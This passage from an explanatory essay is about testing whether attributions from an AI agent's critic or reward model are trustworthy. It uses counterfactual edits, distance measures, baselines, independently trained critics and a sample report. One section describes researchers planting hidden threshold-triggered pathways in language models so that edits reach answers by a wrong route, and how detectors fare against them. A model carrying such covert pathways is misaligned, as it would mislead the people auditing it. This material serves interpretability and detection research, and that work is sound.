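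A critic has only one output, so the equivalent correction would be a × V + b, with the same a and b for every edited plan. This could cancel a constant penalty for unfamiliar plans, but it could also cancel the value the investigator is trying to measure. If every edit used to fit the correction removes a concept worth 10 points, the best fit to the original scores is a = 1 and b = 10, which gives each of those concepts a credit of 0. Any least-squares fit of this kind makes the credits average zero over the edits used to fit it. It would be safer to fit the correction on edits that shouldn't change the score, if the investigator can find some.

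Sridhar and colleagues also found that using the built-in support for missing values in XGBoost, a popular program for learning from tables, increased the bias on two of their three tabular datasets. A plausible reason is that a model can accept blank entries without having learned what to do with them.

### Training on edited answers

Developers can also train a critic on complete but edited cases, each labeled with its value. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, does this for reward models with a method called Crome. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one of these qualities, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

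These rewrites have side effects too, which the researchers acknowledge. A clearer answer may also be longer, for example, so the reward model could learn to prefer length. To counter this, they take the same two answers and pair them with an unrelated question. Both answers are now useless, so the reward model should score them equally, however much they differ in length. If Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ is the function that turns it into a probability of preferring the first answer, the penalty for this pair is

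−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)].

It is lowest, at about 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 if they differ by 2.

With a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model that compared answers in pairs, this raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 81.2% to 87.8%. An earlier method that also added artificial training pairs reached 82.5%. Crome was also more accurate than both on 21 of 23 kinds of altered text, such as paraphrases and added irrelevant code, none of which it had trained on. But on RewardBench's hardest chat questions, it did worse than the earlier method in three of six comparisons.

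Training like Crome's could determine the credit for paying in the restaurant example, although Crome isn't designed to measure what a critic values. Suppose the developer adds unpaid meals to the training data and gives them a value of −5. None of the five critics that fitted the original plans fits the new ones. A critic that fits must score an unpaid meal at −5, so paying gets a credit of 6 − (−5) = 11. The credit now depends on the developer's choice of −5 instead of the starting weights.

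### A different critic

The main objection to all this training is that it produces a different critic. An agent may have been choosing plans with 10A − 4B. If an investigator retrains that critic and then measures a credit of 11 for paying, the result applies to the new critic. The old one still scores an unpaid meal at 10, and it may keep doing so in agents that already use it.

Retraining can change the critic substantially. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on rewritten answers to reduce their bias toward features such as jargon and vagueness. The models' disagreement with the majority of human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of cases. But disagreement about structured answers, such as lists, rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and about flattery from 40.6% to 44.4%. The researchers attribute these increases to overcorrection, because the original models had not overvalued either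 feature. A developer might reasonably accept that trade-off, but measurements on the retrained models would poorly reflect the biases of the original ones.

Hase and colleagues accept the premise of this objection. They write that a model trained on the edited inputs would be a different model, and they criticise methods that train a separate model just to evaluate explanations, since it may not behave like the model doing the task. They propose training the task model on inputs with missing parts from the start, so that the explanations describe the same model that does the task.

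This seems right for a developer who can plan ahead and is willing to lose a little accuracy. It is harder for an agent like the one Byrnes describes, which would keep learning, so the training with gaps would also have to continue and cover concepts that didn't exist when it began. Hiding random parts of each plan would remove the need to list the concepts, but the critic would have to generalise from a small sample of the possible combinations of gaps. Hase and colleagues also can't guarantee that their training removes all influence of the random starting weights.

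An investigator who receives a finished agent can't start again, but can fine-tune a copy of its critic. The copy may be unreliable even if it scores the agent's usual plans exactly as the original does. All five restaurant critics passed that test, yet their credits for paying ranged from −4 to 6.

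## Checking and reporting an attribution

Suppose an investigator removes a concept from a plan and the score drops by 3. The plan may have lost something the critic scores highly, or it may just have become unlike anything in the critic's training. One way to find out is to measure how far the edited state lies from natural ones. Nearest-neighbour distance measures how far it is from the closest recorded natural state, and local-PCA distance measures how far it is from a flat surface fitted through a group of nearby natural states.

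Measures like these can detect inputs unlike the training data. In *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021) trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing. The network often classified a shirt as an eight with about 99% confidence. They recommend the trust score, which divides an image's distance from the nearest other class by its distance from the class the network predicted. The clothing had significantly lower trust scores than the digits.

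A strange input doesn't always get a misleading score. A plan that leaves a meal unpaid is strange, but restaurant critic 6A doesn't take the bill into account, so this strangeness doesn't affect its score. To judge a distance measure, researchers need edits for which they already know whether the strangeness caused the result.

### Hidden pathways with a known answer

Liu and Chen created such edits by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to choose between two answers, such as "is" or "are" after "The keys near the cabinet", or "he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said that". Each planted unit switched on only above a threshold, which they set just above the highest value any of their test sentences reached. The pathways therefore never affected the models' ordinary answers, but an edit could trigger them.

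They then made about 1.4 million edits intended to flip an answer. Whenever an edit succeeded, they checked whether it still succeeded with the planted pathways switched off. If it didn't, the model had reached the expected answer by the wrong route.

Liu and Chen scored each distance measure by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong-route success gets a higher distance than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. On the he-or-she task, the nearest-neighbour and local-PCA distances scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the wrong-route successes tended to lie closer to natural states than the genuine ones did. On the other task, neither distance scored above 0.62. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while the model's own route often needs a larger one.

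The distances did better when tested on all edits, including those that failed to flip the answer. They scored between 0.53 and 0.84 at identifying edits in which a pathway supplied more than half of the decision. A large distance is therefore some reason to doubt an edit, but when an edit has produced the expected result, a small distance doesn't make it more trustworthy.

### Testing whether the strangeness matters

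Grant and colleagues propose a test that asks whether the unnatural part of an edit has any effect. They call it Algorithm 1, and it works as follows:

1. Find the natural states closest to the edited one, among those with the intended answer, and fit a flat surface through them.
2. Move the edited state to the nearest point on that surface. Subtract this point from the edited state to get the departure, v.
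3. Add v to a range of natural states and record how much each output changes.
4. Call the departure harmless if the largest change is below some tolerance.

The restaurant example is small enough to work through by hand. The natural plans are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the surface is the line through them. The point on that line nearest to the unpaid meal (1, 0) is (0.5, 0.5), which makes v equal to (0.5, −0.5). Adding v to either natural plan changes the scores like this:

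| Critic | Change in score from adding v | Credit for paying |
|---|---|---|
| 6A | +3 | 0 |
| 6B | −3 | 6 |
| 3A + 3B | 0 | 3 |
| 10A − 4B | +7 | −4 |
| 6AB | −1.5 | 6 |

For the four critics without a product term, the credit is 3 minus the change. Training didn't determine how the critic divides the 6 points between eating and paying, and the change is the part of the credit that depends on this division. With a small tolerance, the algorithm would pass only 3A + 3B, but passing wouldn't show that another training run would produce the same critic.

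Grant and colleagues acknowledge that Algorithm 1 is an approximation. It can miss an effect that appears only in contexts outside the test. Its AUROC on Liu and Chen's planted pathways ranged from 0.23 to 0.87. It did much better in a small artificial network with added departures that were harmless by construction. When each detector was set to catch 90% of the harmful cases, Algorithm 1 wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless ones, while the distance measures flagged at least 93%.

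Liu and Chen developed their own test, hidden-pathway contribution. They first record the normal range of every neuron downstream of the edit in natural runs with the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end. They then repeat the edited run with each of those neurons held inside its range. The result is the drop in the model's preference for its answer, divided by a typical preference on natural sentences.

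In the small network that Grant and colleagues built to illustrate hidden pathways, the test would hold unit 3 at zero. This would remove the entire score of the edited state that relied on unit 3 and leave the other edited state's score unchanged.

This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 whenever a planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. Those high scores are partly expected, because the test looks for neurons outside that range. Liu and Chen therefore also planted pathways that spread their effect over 128 neurons and kept each neuron within its range, so that only the combination was unnatural. On the three larger models, the test's score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70.

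Moving the later activity towards similar natural activity before applying the limits raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on one of the two Qwen tasks. On the other Qwen task, the score was 0.48, no better than guessing.

The same gap would affect a restaurant critic. If the critic is 3A + 3B + k × max(0, A − B), and a separate unit computes the last term, the test holds that unit at zero, which removes the unwanted k. But if the critic is 10A − 4B, with one unit for eating and one for paying, both units have ordinary values in the unpaid meal, so the test changes nothing and the credit of −4 remains. Algorithm 1 flags this critic more strongly than any other in the table, which is a good reason to run both tests.

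### How often this happens in ordinary models

Liu and Chen also applied their test to the four models without planted pathways. They counted a success as suspicious if holding the later neurons in range removed more than a typical natural preference. For the usual kinds of edit, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in any model.

The exception came when they trained an edit while barring it from the directions that normally carry the answer. When they barred only the main direction of variation and the direction their ordinary search had found, none of the 2,232 successes in the larger Pythia model was suspicious. Under the same restriction in Qwen, 49 of 154 successes on the is-or-are task were suspicious, as were 10 of 71 on the he-or-she task. The suspicious cases are only candidates, because nobody knows the true route in an unmodified model, and compensation in later layers could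 inflate the measured effect.

The low rates are good news about one kind of error but provide little evidence about the other. When Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-route successes that pushed individual neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that relied on unusual combinations.

Edits that researchers optimise deserve extra suspicion. Distributed alignment search trains an edit to produce the intended answer. When Liu and Chen ran it on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of its successes on the he-or-she task relied mostly on those pathways. In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers cut this share to under 5%. An investigator who keeps adjusting an edit until the critic's score moves as expected is running a similar search, and should test the final edit on plans not used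 for tuning.

### What changes for a critic

Algorithm 1 is quite easy to apply to a critic. The critic's output can be any number, and the investigator can take the nearest natural plans without sorting them by answer. The tolerance should be small compared with the credit. A change of 0.2 hardly matters for a credit of 5, but it could reverse the sign of a credit of 0.1.

The hidden-pathway test needs more adaptation, because it compares an edited run with natural runs that give the same answer, and a critic gives a score rather than choosing an answer. One option is to compare the edited plan with natural plans that have similar scores. That fails when the edited plan scores higher than every natural plan, which is when the investigator most needs a check. Using all natural plans avoids this problem but widens the normal ranges, so the test catches less.

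The result also needs a different scale from the one Liu and Chen use. They divide by a typical preference between two answers, where zero means the model is undecided. A critic's zero is often arbitrary, since adding 100 to every score would leave the agent's choices among complete plans unchanged. A simpler option is to report the credit with and without the limits on later neurons. If the original plan scores 8, the edited plan scores 3, and the limits raise the edited score to 7, the credit falls from 5 to 1, so most of the measured effect depends on activity that natural plans don't produce. The investigator should also run the original plan with the same limits, in case they change its score.

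Liu and Chen tested only choices between two answers, so the adapted test would need its own trial. An investigator could plant a hidden pathway in a copy of the critic and see whether the test finds it.

### Edits that should change nothing

Several checks need only the critic and more edits. The simplest is to run the editing procedure without removing the concept. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder. Rebuilding a state with the autoencoder changes it slightly, so the paper compares each edited state with one that was rebuilt but not edited. If rebuilding lowers a plan's score from 8 to 7.5, and rebuilding it without the concept gives 6, the concept's credit is 1.5, not 2.

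This is one of three checks that Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, derive from the mathematics of cause and effect:

- Setting a concept to the value it already has should change nothing.
- Changing a concept and then changing it back should return the original, provided that the edit doesn't destroy information.
- After the edit, the concept should have the value the investigator intended.

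They repeat the first two operations several times, which makes small corruptions easier to see. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) adds that making edits one at a time should give the same result as making them all at once. For example, removing lunch and then the swim from the seaside trip should give the same plan as removing both together.

An edit that does nothing passes the first two checks perfectly, as *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out. The third check is therefore essential, but it needs a detector for the concept, and the detector can make mistakes. One trained on ordinary seaside trips might infer a car from the parking fee and report that the edit failed. The changing-back check reveals little about a simple swap in a list of concepts, because restoring the old value always restores the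 old plan. It is more useful for language-model rewriters and diffusion models, which may alter other things too. RATE's double rewrite uses a similar round trip to cancel such side effects.

Another check is to remove a concept that the critic should ignore and see whether its credit is close to zero. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, trained five networks on artificial data with four inputs, one of which had no effect on the correct answer. Averaged over the five networks, the irrelevant input got a credit of −0.15, while the others got between 2.23 and 4.65. The −0.15 gives a rough idea of how large a meaningless credit can be.

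Real reward models don't always do so well. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that judge a robot's progress from images and a written instruction. Rewording the instruction shouldn't change the scores, but it made them vary with an average standard deviation of 0.52, compared with 0.09 for repeated identical requests. A credit of 0.3 from one of these models would be hard to trust if the edit also changed the wording.

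A nonzero credit for an irrelevant concept doesn't show whether the edit disturbed the plan or the critic responds to something it should ignore. The irrelevant concept used as a control should depend on the rest of the plan about as much as the concept under study does. A method that removes the colour of the beach towel without disturbing the plan may still disturb it when removing a drive that the parking fee implies.

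### Random edits of equal strength

If removing a concept lowers the score by 3, an investigator should check how often a meaningless edit of similar size would lower it as much. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) runs this check for groups of autoencoder features in a language model. As a control, it removes other features at random until the total activity removed is about as large as in the real edit. The real edit's effect should stand out clearly from those of the controls.

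However, edits of equal size can differ in strength. Under the critic 6A, changing A by 1 moves the score by 6, while changing B by 1 doesn't move it. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) therefore matches edits by how much they disturb a language model's predictions on unrelated text. For a critic, the equivalent would be to match edits by how much they typically change the score on unrelated plans. Matching them by the change on the plan under study would defeat the purpose, because every control would then have the same effect as the real edit.

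The choice of random edits matters too. Luo, Liang and Xuan pushed a Qwen model away from flattering its users. They compared this push with three kinds of control, 320 of each, and measured the similarity between two directions by their cosine (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated).

| Source of the direction | Average effect, or 95th percentile for controls | Controls that beat the real push |
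|---|---|---|
| The real push | 4.23 | – |
| Any random direction | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| A random mix of the eight main directions in the model's activity | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| The original data with random signs | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

Random directions are easy to beat, because in a space with thousands of dimensions almost all of them are unrelated to the real one. The controls in the last row can be too similar to the real push. That push is an average of differences between paired examples, and the controls reverse each difference with a probability of one half before averaging. A quarter of these controls still had a cosine above 0.5 with the real push, and all four that beat it were above 0.8. Luo, Liang and Xuan advise publishing these similarities along with the result.

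They also reversed the real push, which changed the effect from 4.23 to −3.90. If a critic responds roughly linearly and weakening a concept by a small amount lowers the score by 1, strengthening it by the same amount should raise the score by about 1. A yes-or-no concept, such as full payment, may not allow this check, since a plan can't naturally include more than one full payment.

### Other baselines

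Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of a credit. Sarpong and Commey cite an image study in which zero and average baselines gave different signs for most features, with the same model and input. They regard this as a failure only if the investigator doesn't name the baseline or presents the result as the only correct one.

The expected credit therefore depends on the baseline. If a yes-or-no concept appears in 80% of the reference plans and the critic responds linearly, a credit of 5 with a baseline of zero should fall to 1 when the baseline is the average. If it falls to −2 instead, the investigator should look for a nonlinear response or an edited plan that the critic has no basis for scoring.

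When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey suggest first confirming that both explain the same output and divide the input into the same parts. They then suggest comparing the methods' baselines and definitions of absence, and running each method for longer to estimate the sampling error. A disagreement is worth reporting as real only if it remains after these checks.

### Independently trained critics

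An investigator who can train several critics on the same data, from different random starting points, can see whether they disagree about a credit, as the five restaurant critics did. If training determined the credit, the critics should roughly agree.

Reward models often fail this test. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data, changing only the small final part of the network that produces the score. On identical responses, their scores had an average variance above 4, or a standard deviation of about 2. A model that scores everything 2 points too high would still give the same credits, because credits are differences between scores. But the researchers found that constant offsets like this couldn't explain all of the disagreement.

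The critics' disagreement tends to grow outside their training data. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), 25 reward models had similar accuracy on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) had already found the same pattern in many kinds of deep learning, and noted that this is why groups of models are good at detecting unfamiliar inputs. An investigator can therefore compare how much the critics disagree about the original plan and about the edited one. If their scores differ by 0.3 on the original plan and by 4 on the edited one, the edited plan is probably unlike the data they were trained on.

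The sign of an effect can depend on the training run. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained an agent three times for accuracy and measured how much its behaviour depended on its stated reasoning. The results were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each was statistically significant within its own run, so a researcher with only one of these agents would have had no reason to doubt the sign.

Laberge and colleagues propose reporting only statements on which all well-performing models agree. Four of their five networks ranked one input above another, although the two were equally important in the data. The network that disagreed was the second most accurate, so a majority vote would have discarded a good model. Under their rule, an investigator can't rank the two inputs but can still say that both matter more than the irrelevant input.

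Agreement is weaker evidence if the critics have a lot in common. Restaurant critics that all start with weights of zero will all become 3A + 3B, but only because they share that starting point. In *Helping or Herding?*, reward models agreed much less when they came from different pretraining runs, so an investigator should vary the pretraining if possible. If the question is about one particular critic, the credit can still be correct when other critics disagree, but it describes an accident of that critic's training.

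### Natural plans and the agent's own choices

If the agent has considered similar plans without the concept, the investigator can compare the edited plan's score with theirs. The scores should be close, after allowing for other differences between the plans. Delaney and colleagues found that a network was much more certain about real comparison images than about generated ones. For images that the network had misclassified, they retrieved the most similar real image from another class. The network's average confidence was about 0.93 for these, compared with 0.67 for images generated by a popular method. The real images were less similar to the originals, though, and the same will often be true of plans. The unpaid meal has no natural plan to compare with, and the investigator should report this.

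The last check is whether the credit predicts what the agent chooses. Suppose lunch on the pier has a credit of 3. The investigator can offer the agent a choice between the trip with lunch and the same trip with a boat ride instead. The agent should keep lunch if the critic scores the boat ride at 2 in similar plans, and switch if the critic scores it at 4. If the agent switches only when the alternative is worth 7, the credit leaves out some of the value the agent places on lunch.

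Both options need to be plans the agent could have produced by itself, or the check has the same problem as the original edit. The check may also fail because the agent's world model put the removed concept back, or because another part of the agent overrode the critic.

Passing the check shows that the credit describes this agent's preferences, however odd they are. *Helping or Herding?* found that language models trained with a particular reward model became closely tuned to that model's preferences. If an agent's critic overrates boat rides, the agent will choose them and the check will pass.

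Grant and colleagues also recommend testing any edit in several contexts and reporting how far the edited states depart from natural ones, even when the results look sensible.

### A model report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution, but a report on a single concept can still be short. In this invented example, a household robot plans to bake bread and take a loaf to a neighbour, who smiles and says thank you.

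**Question.** How does this critic's score respond to the smile if the rest of the plan stays fixed? This is the swap question.

**Original score.** 12.0.

**Baseline.** The value of the smile in 40 recorded visits where the neighbour said thank you without smiling.

The smile's credit varies with the baseline. It is 0.6 with the matched visits, 0.9 with zero and 0.2 with the average. The 0.2 is expected, because two thirds of the reference plans include a smile.

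Removing the smile lowers the score by 0.6, and removing the thank-you lowers it by 0.8. Removing both lowers it by 5.0.

| Check | Smile alone | Smile and thank-you together |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure run with no edit | Passed: score changed by less than 0.1 | Passed: score changed by less than 0.1 |
| Irrelevant concept removed (colour of the neighbour's door) | Passed: credit of 0.0 | Passed: credit of 0.0 |
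| 200 random edits of equal strength | Passed: 95% changed the score by less than 0.3 | Passed: 95% changed the score by less than 0.7 |
| Removed and put back | Passed: score of 12.0 | Passed: score of 11.9 |
| Later neurons held in their natural range | Passed: credit still 0.6 | Passed: credit of 4.7 |
| Five independently trained critics | Passed: credits from 0.4 to 0.8 | Failed: credits from 1.9 to 6.3 |
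| Natural plans without the concept | Passed: scores 0.7 lower on average | Not possible: no recorded visit lacks both |
| The robot's choices | Passed: gave up the smile for a benefit worth 0.7, but not for one worth 0.5 | Not tested |

The critic gives about 0.6 points for the smile when the neighbour also says thank you. It probably gives much more for at least one of the two, but the figure of 5.0 is unreliable because the critic has never scored a visit with neither.
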